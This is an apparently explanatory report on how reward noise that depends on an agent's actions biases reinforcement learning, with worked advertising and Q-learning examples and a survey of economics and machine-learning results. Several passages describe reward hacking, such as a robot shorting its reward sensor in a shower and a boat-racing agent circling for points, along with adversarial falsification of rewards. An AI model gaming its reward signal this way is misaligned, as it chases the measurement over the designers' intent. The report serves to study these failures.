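# Action-dependent reward noise: how a learning agent's own actions bias its training signal

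## What is action-dependent reward noise?

Action-dependent reward noise is error in a learning agent's reward signal that varies with the agent's actions. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. An error that is the same for every action is mostly harmless, because the better action still scores better. But if the error favours some actions over others, the agent may come to prefer an action because of the error, take it more often, and so collect more of the same faulty data.

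### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state s, which includes everything about the present that affects what happens next, and takes an action a. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. After each action, the agent receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an application to online advertising in which the state is the page a user is looking at, the action is the choice of ad, and the reward comes from clicks.

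Rewards keep arriving, so the agent must weigh early ones against late ones. It multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The agent's task is to find the policy with the largest expected discounted sum of rewards.

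Many algorithms get there by way of a quantity written Q(s,a), the expected discounted sum if the agent takes action a in state s and follows some given policy afterwards. For the best policy this becomes Q*, which satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ max Q*(s′,·) ]

Here r(s,a) is the reward, E is the average over possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. An agent that knows Q* can behave optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state. Usually an agent doesn't know the rewards or transition probabilities in advance, so it has to estimate Q*.

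### Where the observed reward enters

Q-learning keeps a table of estimates, and after each step it corrects the one entry for the state and action it has just tried:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ R + γ · max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a) ]

R is the reward the agent received, and α is the learning rate, a small number that shrinks over time. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward plus the highest value in the table for the next state. An error in R therefore directly affects one entry, then spreads through the max term to the entries for earlier states that lead to this one.

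Policy-gradient methods don't need the table. They describe the policy with adjustable parameters, run it, and change the parameters so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely. R weights each change, so these methods reinforce an action too strongly when its reward is inflated. The total reward varies a lot from run to run, which slows learning.

Actor-critic methods reduce that variance by adding a learned evaluator. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an actor that chooses actions and a critic that evaluates them and supplies the signal from which the actor learns. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Luo and Zhang, 2021) analyses a version in which R appears only in the critic's update. The critic's errors still affect the actor, because the actor learns to favour actions that the critic rates highly.

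All of these learners are model-free, meaning they adjust values or a policy directly from R. A model-based learner first estimates how states change and which actions earn reward, then plans with those estimates. Its reward estimates still usually come from the same R.

### Why ordinary noise only slows learning

Li and colleagues write the observed reward as

R = r(s,a) + ε

where r is the true reward, the thing the designer wants maximised, and ε is the reward noise. Standard methods assume that ε averages to zero for every state and action, or E[ε | s,a] = 0. Individual rewards may be badly off, provided they are right on average.

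In the simplest case, there is one state, γ = 0, and the learning rate is 1/n on the n-th try of an action. The table entry is then the average of all the rewards received for that action. If the errors in those rewards are independent with standard deviation σ, the error in the average shrinks as σ/√n. If two actions differ by 0.1 in true reward, estimating that difference with a standard error of 0.05 takes 800 tries of each action when σ = 1 and 3,200 when σ = 2. Doubling the noise quadruples the number of tries needed, but the averages still converge to the true rewards.

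The same holds when there are many states and future rewards matter. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, in *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, proved that tabular Q-learning converges to the optimal values even when rewards are random, as long as their variance is bounded. The learning rates must sum to infinity, so that the estimates can move as far as needed, while their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, reached a similar result under two explicit conditions on the noise. It must average to zero given everything that has happened so far, and the choice of which entry to update must not depend on noise that has yet to occur. The second condition fails in one of the cases below.

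*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) describes the classical results as assuming either deterministic rewards or light-tailed noise, in which extreme values are very rare. For convergence in the limit, however, finite variance is enough in the proofs of both Jaakkola and colleagues and Tsitsiklis. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2020) studied Q-learning on a reward signal that is right on average but more variable than the true reward. They proved that Q-learning still reaches the optimum, but that the extra variance raises the number of samples in their guarantee.

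### What Q-learning converges to when the noise has a bias

Now drop the assumption. Let b(s,a) be the average reward noise for a given state and action:

b(s,a) = E[ε | s,a]

This is the reward bias. To see its effect, split the observed reward differently:

R = [ r(s,a) + b(s,a) ] + [ ε − b(s,a) ]

The second bracket averages to zero by construction, so the observed reward is r + b plus noise that averages to zero, and the convergence theorem applies with r + b in place of r. Tabular Q-learning therefore finds the best policy for r + b, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and b doesn't change while the agent learns. If that policy isn't also the best one for r, more data brings the agent closer to the wrong policy.

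Whether it is wrong depends on how b compares with the gaps between actions. Consider a single state that repeats forever, with γ = 0.9 and two actions:

| Action | True reward r | Reward bias b | Average observed reward | True value Q* | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 11.0 |

The learner ends up always choosing B. It expects a discounted total reward of 11 but gets 8, whereas always choosing A would have given 10. If the bias on B had been 0.1, its average observed reward would have been 0.9, and the learner would still have chosen A. In a one-state problem, the ranking flips only when the difference in bias exceeds the difference in true reward.

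*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) analyzes the general case of an attacker who falsifies the signal. (The paper uses costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) If the falsified signal is always the same for the same state and action, Q-learning converges to the optimum of the falsified problem. The error in any Q-value is at most the largest falsification multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). This factor is 20 at γ = 0.95 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so a small error per step can mean a large error in value.

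A large error in value does not necessarily produce a bad policy, though. A constant bias on every state and action reaches the bound exactly, but in a task that never ends, it shifts every Q-value by the same amount. The ranking of actions stays the same, so the agent behaves as it would have without the error. The effect on the policy depends on how b differs between actions and between the states those actions lead to.

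Huang and Zhu also derive a safety margin, which is a radius around the true costs. Falsified costs within that radius cannot make Q-learning adopt a particular wrong policy. In the example above, the radius is 0.01. The margin is valid but very cautious in this example, because flipping the ranking takes a bias of more than 0.1 on each action, downwards on A and upwards on B.

The bias depends on the size of the reward errors as well as how often they occur. If one reading in a hundred is too high by 50, the average is too high by 0.5. In the extreme case, *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) proves that an adversary who can alter a small fraction of the rewards at will can cause arbitrarily large errors in ordinary Q-learning.

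The r + b result applies to learners that use a table. When there are too many states for a table, the learner fits a formula with a few parameters. Li and colleagues show that the equation for its limit then has an extra term, the average of the noise multiplied by the formula's features. That average is taken over the states and actions the agent visits, so the error changes when the policy changes. This dependence can produce reinforcement bias, the long-run error of a learner that keeps updating its policy on data it produced.

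### Three kinds of dependence on the action

The noise can depend on the action in at least three ways. This division organizes the literature for this report and is not an established taxonomy. Researchers often use different terms for overlapping cases. Li and colleagues use the economics term "endogeneity", Wang and colleagues write about perturbed rewards, and others write about corruption.

**Unequal-variance noise** averages to zero for every action but is larger for some actions than for others. For example, a student might choose between a multiple-choice test, which a machine marks without mistakes, and an essay, which goes to whichever examiner is free. Some examiners are generous and others strict, in equal measure, so neither option has a reward bias (b = 0) and tabular Q-learning eventually reaches the right answer. Its behavior before then is less clear, since a few unlucky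 essay marks could put the student off essays altogether. Li and colleagues distinguish this kind of error, which comes from trying an action too seldom, from error in the rewards themselves, because the two need different corrections.

**Confounded noise** is correlated with the action because both depend on something the learner does not observe. Li and colleagues describe a manager who sets each month's advertising budget according to the number of visitors to a website. Consumer sentiment, which she cannot see, raises both the number of visitors and total sales. Her high-spending months therefore tend to be months of good sentiment, when sales are high partly for reasons unrelated to the ads, and her records make the ads look more effective than they are. The condition in Tsitsiklis fails here because her choice of budget carries information about an error she has not yet seen. Confounding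 also means that b is no longer a fixed property of the action, since a different rule for setting the budget would produce a different b.

**Action-caused corruption** is an error that the action itself produces. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a household robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. They also describe a real case, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. Such errors are often as large as the reward scale. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and b can be close to 1, the bound from Huang and Zhu covers the whole range of possible values and so guarantees nothing. Everitt and colleagues also saw the ranking reverse in a simulation,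 where Q-learning settled on a tile with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, although goal tiles with a reward of 0.9 were available.

### What the data can reveal

The three cases can look identical in a log of states, actions and rewards. Suppose action B has averaged 1.1 and action A has averaged 1.0. If B's rewards are merely noisier, its lead may be luck, and the learner can find out from the rewards alone by trying both actions enough times.

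Collecting more of the same data does not fix confounding. The manager could keep records for many years and still overrate her ads, because spending and sentiment would keep moving together. She needs something that changes visitor numbers or spending without affecting sentiment. Li and colleagues suggest a change in the website's ranking in search advertising. If sales respond to such a change, sentiment cannot be the reason.

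Corruption that the action causes remains even under this test. The sensor reads the maximum whether the robot enters the shower by choice or by the toss of a coin. Everitt and colleagues, who formalise such cases as corrupt-reward decision problems, prove that the true reward is impossible to learn without further assumptions. Take any true reward function with values between 0 and 1, and replace each reward r with 1 − r. Some pattern of corruption will make this inverted world produce exactly the same observed rewards as the original. An agent cannot tell the two apart, and any policy that does well in one does badly in the other. The worst-case shortfall of any policy, compared with an agent that knew the truth, is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

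The robot might decide that the shower reward is fake and bake cakes instead, but its data are also consistent with the cake reward being the fake one. To do better, it needs information from outside the reward stream, such as an assurance from its designers that the readings it gets in their laboratory are correct.

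## How does the loop between policy and data enlarge the bias?

The manager with the advertising budget has misleading records from the start because consumer sentiment moves visitors and sales together. Economists have methods for handling this fault in a fixed set of records. But the manager raises her budget after reading her records, and the larger budget shapes the next set.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity* that this back-and-forth between analysing data and generating it creates a distinct error, which they call reinforcement bias. Their working paper is a later, retitled version of *Causal Reinforcement Learning* and adds a fourth author, Zigan Wang. In October 2025, Li and colleagues listed it as under minor revision at the *Journal of Econometrics*. The advertising figures below follow the 2022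 version.

### The manager's problem

Let s be the number of visitors in a month and a the amount of advertising the manager buys. The true reward is

r(s,a) = θ*·s·a − a²/2

The first term is the income from the ads, which increases with the number of visitors. The second is the cost, which rises faster than the amount of advertising. The number θ* measures how effective the ads really are.

Advertising is at its best level a when one more unit brings in as much as it costs. An extra unit raises income by θ*s and cost by a, so the best policy is a = θ*s. The manager knows the form of this problem and the cost of ads but not θ*, so she uses her current estimate θ instead and follows the policy a = θs.

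The example also includes reward noise with an average of βa², where β is a number between 0 and 1, so doubling the advertising quadruples the average error.

Under the best policy, the true reward is θ*²s²/2 and the average noise is βθ*²s², so the noise is 2β times the true reward. The profits in her records are therefore 20% too high when β = 0.1 and double what she earned when β = 0.5. Most of the example uses β = 0.5, which makes the effect easy to see but is a very large error and not an estimate for any actual firm.

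### What she learns from one set of records

Suppose the manager keeps to one policy for many months and then estimates θ*. She knows what the ads cost, so she adds that back to the observed reward. On average, this leaves

R + a²/2 = θ*·s·a + β·a²

Her policy was a = θs, so a² is the same thing as θ·s·a. Substituting gives

R + a²/2 = (θ* + βθ)·s·a

From her records, she estimates the coefficient of s·a as θ* + βθ. The true coefficient is θ*, so the fixed-policy bias, meaning the error in an estimate from data gathered under one unchanging policy, is βθ.

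She always buys advertising in proportion to visitors, so a² and s·a rise and fall together, and she can't distinguish the noise from extra effectiveness. More months of the same records would shrink the standard error but wouldn't remove the bias.

Suppose θ* = 0.25, β = 0.5, and she starts with the right policy, a = 0.25s. In a month with 4 visitors (in whatever units), she buys 1 unit of advertising. The ads bring in 1 and cost 0.5, so the true reward is 0.5. The noise averages 0.5, so on average she observes a reward of 1. Adding back the cost gives 1.5, and dividing by s·a = 4 gives an estimate of 0.375 for θ*.

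### What happens when she acts on it

The manager concludes that her ads are more effective than she thought and switches to a = 0.375s. In a month with 4 visitors, she now buys 1.5 units. The average noise grows from 0.5 to 1.125, and the new records give an estimate of 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.4375. She updates her policy again, and the cycle repeats. The table shows the progression for months with 4 visitors.

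| Policy θ | Ads bought | True reward | Average noise | Average observed reward | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 0.375 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.5 | 0.4375 |
| 0.4375 | 1.75 | 0.219 | 1.531 | 1.75 | 0.469 |
| 0.469 | 1.875 | 0.117 | 1.758 | 1.875 | 0.484 |
| 0.5 (limit) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

Her observed reward rises after every update, while her true reward falls to zero. She can measure only the observed reward, so each change of policy looks like a success to her.

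The estimates approach a fixed point, a value that generates data from which she estimates the same value again. To find it, set the new estimate equal to the old one:

θ = θ* + βθ, so θ = θ*/(1 − β)

With θ* = 0.25 and β = 0.5, this is 0.5, twice the true value. (The formula gives the place where the estimates settle only if they do settle, which depends on the size of β.)

At the fixed point, nothing in her records looks wrong. In the first row of the table, she expected a reward of 0.5 but observed 1 on average, so she had a reason to look for a mistake. By the last row, she expects 0.5 × 4 × 2 − 2 = 2, and that is what she observes. Updating has removed the mismatch by moving her to a policy under which her wrong model fits the data.

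The calculation assumes that she throws away her old records at each update. If she pools them with the new ones instead, the records from the early months, when budgets were modest, hold the estimate down for a while. Their share of the data shrinks over time, so she still reaches the same fixed point, but more slowly.

### How much of the bias comes from the loop?

Starting from the correct policy, the estimate after n updates is

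θ* · (1 + β + β² + … + βⁿ)

The 1 is the true value, and the β is the bias she gets from analysing records made under the correct policy, which she would have even if she never acted on the result. The terms from β² onwards exist only because she changed her policy and collected new data.

The long-run bias therefore splits into two parts:

total bias = βθ* + β²θ*/(1 − β)

With θ* = 0.25 and β = 0.5, the fixed-policy part of the error is 0.125 and the loop adds another 0.125, doubling the error. The loop matters much less when β is smaller. With β = 0.1, the fixed-policy part is 0.025 and the loop adds 0.003.

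Here, "reinforcement bias" means the total long-run gap between the learned and the true parameter, which is 0.25 in this example. "The loop's addition" means the 0.125 of that gap that the loop adds. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* uses "reinforcement bias" for the total in some places and for the loop's addition in others. The abstract by Li and colleagues suggests the narrower meaning, because it describes reinforcement bias as worsening an existing endogeneity problem.

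The split also depends on which policy is used as the baseline. Suppose an analyst receives only the manager's latest records, made under a = 0.5s. The fixed-policy bias in those records is β × 0.5 = 0.25, which is all of the bias, so the analyst would see no sign that half of it came from earlier updates. Someone who audits the manager's first set of records and finds an error of 0.125 will underestimate the eventual bias by half.

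### What the error costs

A wrong estimate matters because the manager acts on it. Under the policy a = θs, her true reward is s²(θ*θ − θ²/2). Dividing by the best possible value, θ*²s²/2, gives her share of the optimum:

share = 1 − (θ/θ* − 1)²

At the fixed point, θ/θ* is 1/(1 − β), so her share becomes 1 − (β/(1 − β))². If she had updated only once, from records made under the correct policy, θ/θ* would have been 1 + β and her share 1 − β². The table compares the two cases for θ* = 0.25.

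| β | Learned θ in the long run | Fixed-policy bias | Loop's addition | Share of optimum after one update | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.278 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 0.313 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 96% | 94% |
| 0.3 | 0.357 | 0.075 | 0.032 | 91% | 82% |
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 84% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 75% | 0% |

The missed profit grows with the square of the bias. At β = 0.5 the loop doubles the bias and so quadruples the missed profit, from a quarter of the possible profit to all of it. She buys twice as much advertising as she should and does no better than if she had bought none. Above β = 0.5 she loses money, and at β = 0.6 her loss is 125% of what she could have earned.

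At the other end of the table, where profits look 20% too high under the best policy (β = 0.1), she loses only about 1% in the long run, with or without the loop. The loss is small because the reward is nearly flat around the best budget, so a small deviation barely lowers it. The same will be true of other problems in which the action varies continuously and the reward has a smooth peak. It is not true when the agent must choose between separate options, as in the two-action example with A and B.

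### Does the loop always make things worse?

The loop between policy and data does not enlarge the bias. The claim that it does assumes that the average noise is βa², so the error grows when the manager decides to advertise more. Consumer sentiment may not work this way. If sentiment brings in visitors and also makes them buy more, the extra sales depend on how many visitors came, not on how much she spends on ads.

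Suppose instead that the average noise is 0.03125s². Under her original policy, a = 0.25s, this equals 0.5a², so her first set of records will look the same on average in both cases, and her first estimate will again be 0.375.

After that, the two cases diverge. Here, advertising increases but the noise does not, so the error per unit of advertising falls. Under a policy a = θs, the estimate is now 0.25 + 0.03125/θ, which gives 0.333 in the next round, then 0.344, and settles at about 0.342. The loop reduces the bias by about a quarter, from 0.125 in the first round to 0.092 in the long run.

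The loop also helps when the noise makes ads look worse than they are. With average noise of −0.5a², the manager's first estimate is 0.125, too low by 0.125. She cuts her advertising, which shrinks the noise, and her next estimate rises to 0.1875. She settles at 0.167, too low by 0.083. In the long run she earns 89% of the optimum, compared with 75% if she had stopped after one update.

The loop enlarges the bias when acting on an overestimate produces more of the error that caused it, and partly corrects the bias when acting on the estimate produces less of that error. Li and colleagues' claim that the interaction between policy and data exacerbates the endogeneity problem is therefore right for the noise in their example, but not in general.

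The manager can't tell which case she is in from records made under one policy, but changing the policy gives her a clue. If the estimate rises from 0.375 to 0.4375 after she raises her budget, the noise is growing with her spending. If it falls back to 0.333, the noise probably depends on the visitors. An estimate that keeps changing after each policy update is a sign that the model is wrong, since the true θ* does not depend on her budget.

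### When today's ads bring tomorrow's visitors

So far, advertising has affected only the month in which she buys it. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* also has a table of the bias when actions change future states. At β = 0.5, the bias is then 0.362 instead of 0.250, which is 45% larger with the same noise parameter.

When ads also bring in future visitors, the manager has a second reason to buy ads. She values those visitors because she can advertise to them, and she overestimates how well that advertising will work. She therefore overvalues them and buys more ads today to attract them. The extra ads add to the noise, which raises her estimate again.

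A simplified case, with numbers picked for easy arithmetic, shows the size of each effect. Suppose that the average of next month's s² is 1 + 0.2·s·a, and that she discounts next month by γ = 0.9. Let k stand for the value she places on each unit of s·a, counting both this month's income and the later benefit. She follows a = ks, and a month with s visitors is then worth k²s²/2 to her, plus a constant. One more unit of s·a today raises next month's average s² by 0.2, which is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × k²/2 = 0.09k². If she knew the truth, k would satisfy

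k = 0.25 + 0.09k²

In the long run with noise, it satisfies

k = 0.25 + 0.5k + 0.09k²

The smaller solutions are 0.256 for the right answer and 0.556 for the manager's. Without the effect on future visitors, they were 0.25 and 0.5. Including that effect raises the right answer by only 0.006 but the manager's by 0.056, which widens the gap between them from 0.25 to 0.30.

The difference comes from the k² term. The learner values future visitors at k²/2 per unit of s², and because its k is a little more than twice the correct one, it values them at nearly five times what they are worth. It applies its inflated estimate twice, to today's ads and again to the visitors those ads will bring. This effect is larger for a learner that gives more weight to the future or whose actions affect it more strongly.

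### The extra term in Q-learning

The manager has a single number to estimate. Reinforcement learning programs often have thousands or millions, but the noise enters in the same way.

The formula that stands in for a large table is often a weighted sum, w·φ(s,a), where φ(s,a) is a list of features of the state and action and w holds the weights. Q-learning then adjusts the weights instead of table entries:

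w ← w + α · φ(s,a) · [ R + γ · max w·φ(s′,·) − w·φ(s,a) ]

The features appear in front of the bracket because they determine how the update is divided among the weights. When the reward is higher than expected, the weights of the largest features increase the most.

The weights stop drifting when the average update is zero. Splitting R into the true reward and the noise gives the condition

E[ φ · ( r + γ · max w·φ(s′,·) − w·φ ) ] + E[εφ] = 0

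where φ without brackets means φ(s,a). The first term is the equation that Q-learning would solve with correct rewards. The second, E[εφ], is the average product of the noise and the features. If the noise averages to zero for every state and action, E[εφ] is zero too, and standard analyses never have to mention it. If the noise tends to be high when some feature is high, the term is not zero, and that feature's weight ends up wrong.

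The advertising example has one feature, φ = s·a, and no future to consider. When a = θs, the average of εφ is βθ³ times the average of s⁴, and the average of φ² is θ² times the average of s⁴. The estimate shifts by the ratio of the first average to the second, which is βθ, the same fixed-policy bias as before.

The same condition explains why the loop didn't appear in the earlier result that tabular Q-learning finds the best policy for r + b. A table is a special case in which each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 when the agent takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. Each line of the condition then concerns only one pair. Every term on that line, including b(s,a), is multiplied by how often the pair comes up, so the frequency cancels. How often the agent visits a pair therefore doesn't affect the pair's final value, as long as the agent keeps visiting it and b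 stays fixed.

With shared features, the visit frequencies no longer cancel. Each weight is fitted to many state-action pairs at once, and the pairs the agent visits most influence it most, so the weight shifts when the policy changes. For example, the noise attached to a generous budget hardly affects the manager's estimate while she is spending little, but dominates it once she is spending a lot.

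A program that learns from a fixed archive of someone else's decisions also has an E[εφ] term, but the term stays constant during training, so the program gets only the fixed-policy bias. If a program collects its own data, the term changes as the program learns. Li and colleagues let the data-generating process depend on the current parameter value, so their theory covers algorithms that improve their policy while they learn.

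### The same term in the critic

In actor-critic methods, the critic estimates the value of the policy that the actor is currently using. The condition for its weights is nearly the same as for Q-learning. The maximum disappears, and in its place is the action a′ that the actor's policy chooses in the next state:

E[ φ · ( r + γ · w·φ(s′,a′) − w·φ ) ] + E[εφ] = 0

The actor follows the critic's ratings, so the loop now runs through both of them. If the critic overrates large budgets, the actor moves towards them. The critic then has to evaluate a policy that spends more, from noisier data, and its weights move further from the truth.

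Splitting the learner into an actor and a critic may change how quickly the bias grows, since the actor usually learns more slowly, but it leaves E[εφ] in place. Using more data per update doesn't remove the term either, because the critic only solves the wrong equation more precisely. Li and colleagues propose changing the equation by using an instrument, a variable that shifts the state or action but is unrelated to the noise.

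## When does the drift stop at a wrong value, and when does it run away?

The manager's estimates settled at 0.5 because each update moved them half as far as the one before. With stronger noise, they could have kept rising forever. Whether they settle or keep rising depends on how strongly her current policy affects her next estimate.

### The slope of the loop

Let T(θ) be the estimate she gets from a long set of records made under the policy a = θs. With average noise βa²,

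T(θ) = θ* + βθ

This is a straight line with slope β. Its fixed point is θ̄ = θ*/(1 − β), and since T(θ̄) = θ̄, subtracting gives

T(θ) − θ̄ = β(θ − θ̄)

Each full re-estimation therefore multiplies her distance from the fixed point by β. The distance shrinks to zero only if |β| is below 1, which is also the condition that Li and colleagues give. (The current version of their paper replaces the advertising manager with a delivery platform that pays its riders bonuses. Strong bonuses push riders to coax good ratings out of dissatisfied customers, so the error in the platform's figures grows with the bonus. The formulas are the same.)

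At β = 0.5, the estimate's remaining distance to its limit falls below 5% of its starting size after 5 rounds. This takes 29 rounds at β = 0.9 and 299 at β = 0.99. The slower cases also settle further from the truth, at ten times θ* for β = 0.9 and a hundred times θ* for β = 0.99. Above β = 1, each step is larger than the last, and the estimates grow without bound.

The two outcomes look alike early on. Starting from the right policy with θ* = 0.25, five updates take the estimate to 1.17 at β = 0.9 and to 1.93 at β = 1.1. The estimate at β = 0.9 will stop at 2.5, while the other will never stop. The manager can tell the two cases apart by dividing each change in her estimate by the previous change. Her estimates went from 0.25 to 0.375 to 0.4375, so the changes were 0.125 and 0.0625, and dividing the second by the first gives a slope of 0.5.

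If β is negative, the ads look worse than they are and the estimates alternate between values above and below the fixed point. If β is below −1, her first estimate from the right policy is negative, so she stops advertising. Without ads, she collects no records that could correct the estimate.

Most reinforcement learning programs don't re-estimate from scratch. They move a fraction α of the way towards the new estimate:

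θ ← θ + α[T(θ) − θ]

This multiplies the distance from θ̄ by 1 − α(1 − β). The distance shrinks if that number lies between −1 and 1, which requires β < 1 and α < 2/(1 − β). Small enough steps meet the second condition for any β below 1. With β = −2 and α = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.7 and the estimates settle at 0.083. When β is above 1, every step leads away from the fixed point, however small the step is.

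An estimate can look settled while it is still drifting if its steps shrink over time. Suppose the manager averages each new estimate equally with all her earlier ones, so that α = 1/n in round n. Her estimate then takes about 130 rounds to cover 95% of the distance to its final value at β = 0.5, and about five trillion at β = 0.9. After 100 rounds at β = 0.9, it has covered only about 41% of the distance but moves by little more than 0.001 per round.

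### When the line bends

Other kinds of noise make T a curve, and whether the estimates settle then depends on its slope near the fixed point. For the noise that depended on visitors alone, with an average of cs², T(θ) is θ* + c/θ, which has slope −c/θ². Li and colleagues derive its fixed point, which satisfies θ̄² = θ*θ̄ + c. As long as θ* and c are positive, θ̄² is larger than c, so the slope at the fixed point is between −1 and 0 and the estimates settle however large this noise is.

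Effects on future visitors push the other way. In the simplified case from the previous section, the manager's long-run value k satisfied

k = 0.25 + βk + 0.09k²

With β = 0.5, the smaller solution was 0.556, but there is a second at 5. If each update computes the right-hand side from the current k, the slope is β + 0.18k, which is 0.6 at the first solution and 1.4 at the second. So a manager who starts at a k of at least zero but below 5 drifts to 0.556, and one who starts above 5 runs away. As β rises, the two solutions approach each other and meet at β = 0.7. Beyond that there is no fixed point, so k runs away from any starting value. Without the noise, this would not happen until β reached 1.

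Li and colleagues note that Q-learning with shared features can diverge even with unbiased rewards if the policy that collects the data is too far from the best one and the discount factor is not small, so a runaway estimate doesn't prove that the rewards are wrong. Their algorithms keep the parameters within a bounded set, a common precaution against large random jumps. If the noise drives the estimate outwards, such a limit stops it at the edge of the set, where its value depends more on the limit the designer chose than on the data.

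### Resting points of a wrong model

The manager's formula has no term for the noise, so no value of θ makes it correct. Economists call such a model misspecified. The statistician Robert Berk showed that when someone with a misspecified model learns from data they don't influence, their beliefs concentrate on the parameter value whose predictions are closest to the truth. The closest value is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's true probability to the probability the model gives it.

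Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives an example in which a signal is "a" two-thirds of the time, but the agent considers only two possible probabilities for "a", four-fifths and one-half. Four-fifths has the smaller divergence from the true distribution (0.021, versus 0.025 for one-half, in base-10 logarithms), so the agent grows more certain of it as data accumulates, even though both options are wrong.

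When the agent's own actions produce the data, the best-fitting parameter can change with the actions. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a resting point for this situation. It consists of a strategy and a belief that meet two conditions:

1. The strategy is optimal given the belief.
2. The belief contains only parameter values that fit the outcomes best, with each action weighted by how often the strategy chooses it.

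The manager's value of 0.5 meets both conditions if she thinks the errors in her records follow a normal distribution with constant variance. The best fit is then the least-squares estimate she has been using. Her mistake can last because the second condition gives no weight to budgets she never tries, for which her model would predict badly.

Esponda and Pouzo prove, for finite sets of actions and outcomes, that at least one such equilibrium exists, and that if behaviour converges, it converges to one of them. They don't prove that behaviour converges, and one of their examples shows how it can fail to. A monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns more (68 against 20). But the monopolist underestimates how sharply sales fall as the price rises. After charging 2 for a long time, she predicts sales of 10 at the high price,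 which would earn 100, so she switches. After charging 10 for a long time, she finds the low price more attractive and switches back. The only equilibrium is a mixture of the two prices, in which she charges 2 with probability 35/36 and believes that both earn the same.

A wrong model can also lead to the right behaviour. In another of their examples, a worker faces a progressive tax but believes the marginal rate (the tax on one more unit of income) is constant. If she estimates that rate from how tax changes with income, she correctly estimates the average marginal rate around her own income and works the optimal amount. A worker who mistakes her average rate for the marginal one works too much. The damage at a resting point depends on whether the error distorts the comparison between actions.

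Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extend the definition to problems in which actions change future states. They weight the fit by how often each state and action occur together in the long run under the agent's policy. One of their examples is close to confounded noise. An investor believes that shocks to her preferences are unrelated to shocks to productivity. If the two are positively correlated, she invests more when productivity is low. Her records then contain too many poor returns, so she underestimates productivity and invests too little.

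The link between learning and equilibrium is weaker in this setting. It holds if the agent is impatient enough, but a patient agent might leave an equilibrium because she also considers how new observations would change her beliefs. For her, the link holds only at steady states where she thinks she has nothing left to learn.

### Misdirected learning that feeds itself

A learner can enter such a loop even when its observations are right on average. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies a person who overrates his own ability and never revises that opinion. When his team does worse than he expected, he blames his teammates and takes more control. This lowers the team's output, so he thinks even less of his teammates.

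A simplified version of one of their examples has the same arithmetic as the manager's. Suppose output is his ability plus the teammates' quality, minus a loss equal to half the mismatch between his level of control and the level that would suit them. He overrates himself by 1. If D is the amount by which he underrates his teammates, then in the long run

D = 1 + 0.5D

so D = 2. The slope is 0.5, the rate at which a mismatch reduces output. If he had to keep the right level of control throughout, he would underrate them by only 0.67, so his freedom to act on what he learns triples the error. A steeper loss makes it larger still. Heidhues and colleagues prove this more generally: the more a wrong action costs, the further his actions end up from the best one.

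For someone who underrates himself by 1, the slope changes sign. He overrates his teammates by D, where D = 1 − 0.5D, so D is about 0.67. If he couldn't adjust, he would overrate them by 2. Overconfidence is like noise that grows with the budget, and underconfidence is like noise that makes ads look bad.

Heidhues and colleagues also prove that beliefs converge with probability 1 under regularity conditions, one of which is that there is only one resting point. At that point, the overconfident person predicts average output correctly, and the errors he infers have the same distribution as the true ones, so a statistical test based on those errors would not show that his model is wrong.

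Experiments with people support the theory. In *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?* (2020), overconfident subjects put in less effort, and their beliefs about a marker's accuracy got worse as they learnt. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports that letting biased subjects experiment and gather new information did not help them and sometimes harmed them.

### Performative prediction

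Machine-learning researchers found the same kind of loop when they studied predictions that change what they predict. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative and analyse what happens when an organisation repeatedly deploys a model, collects the resulting data and fits a new model.

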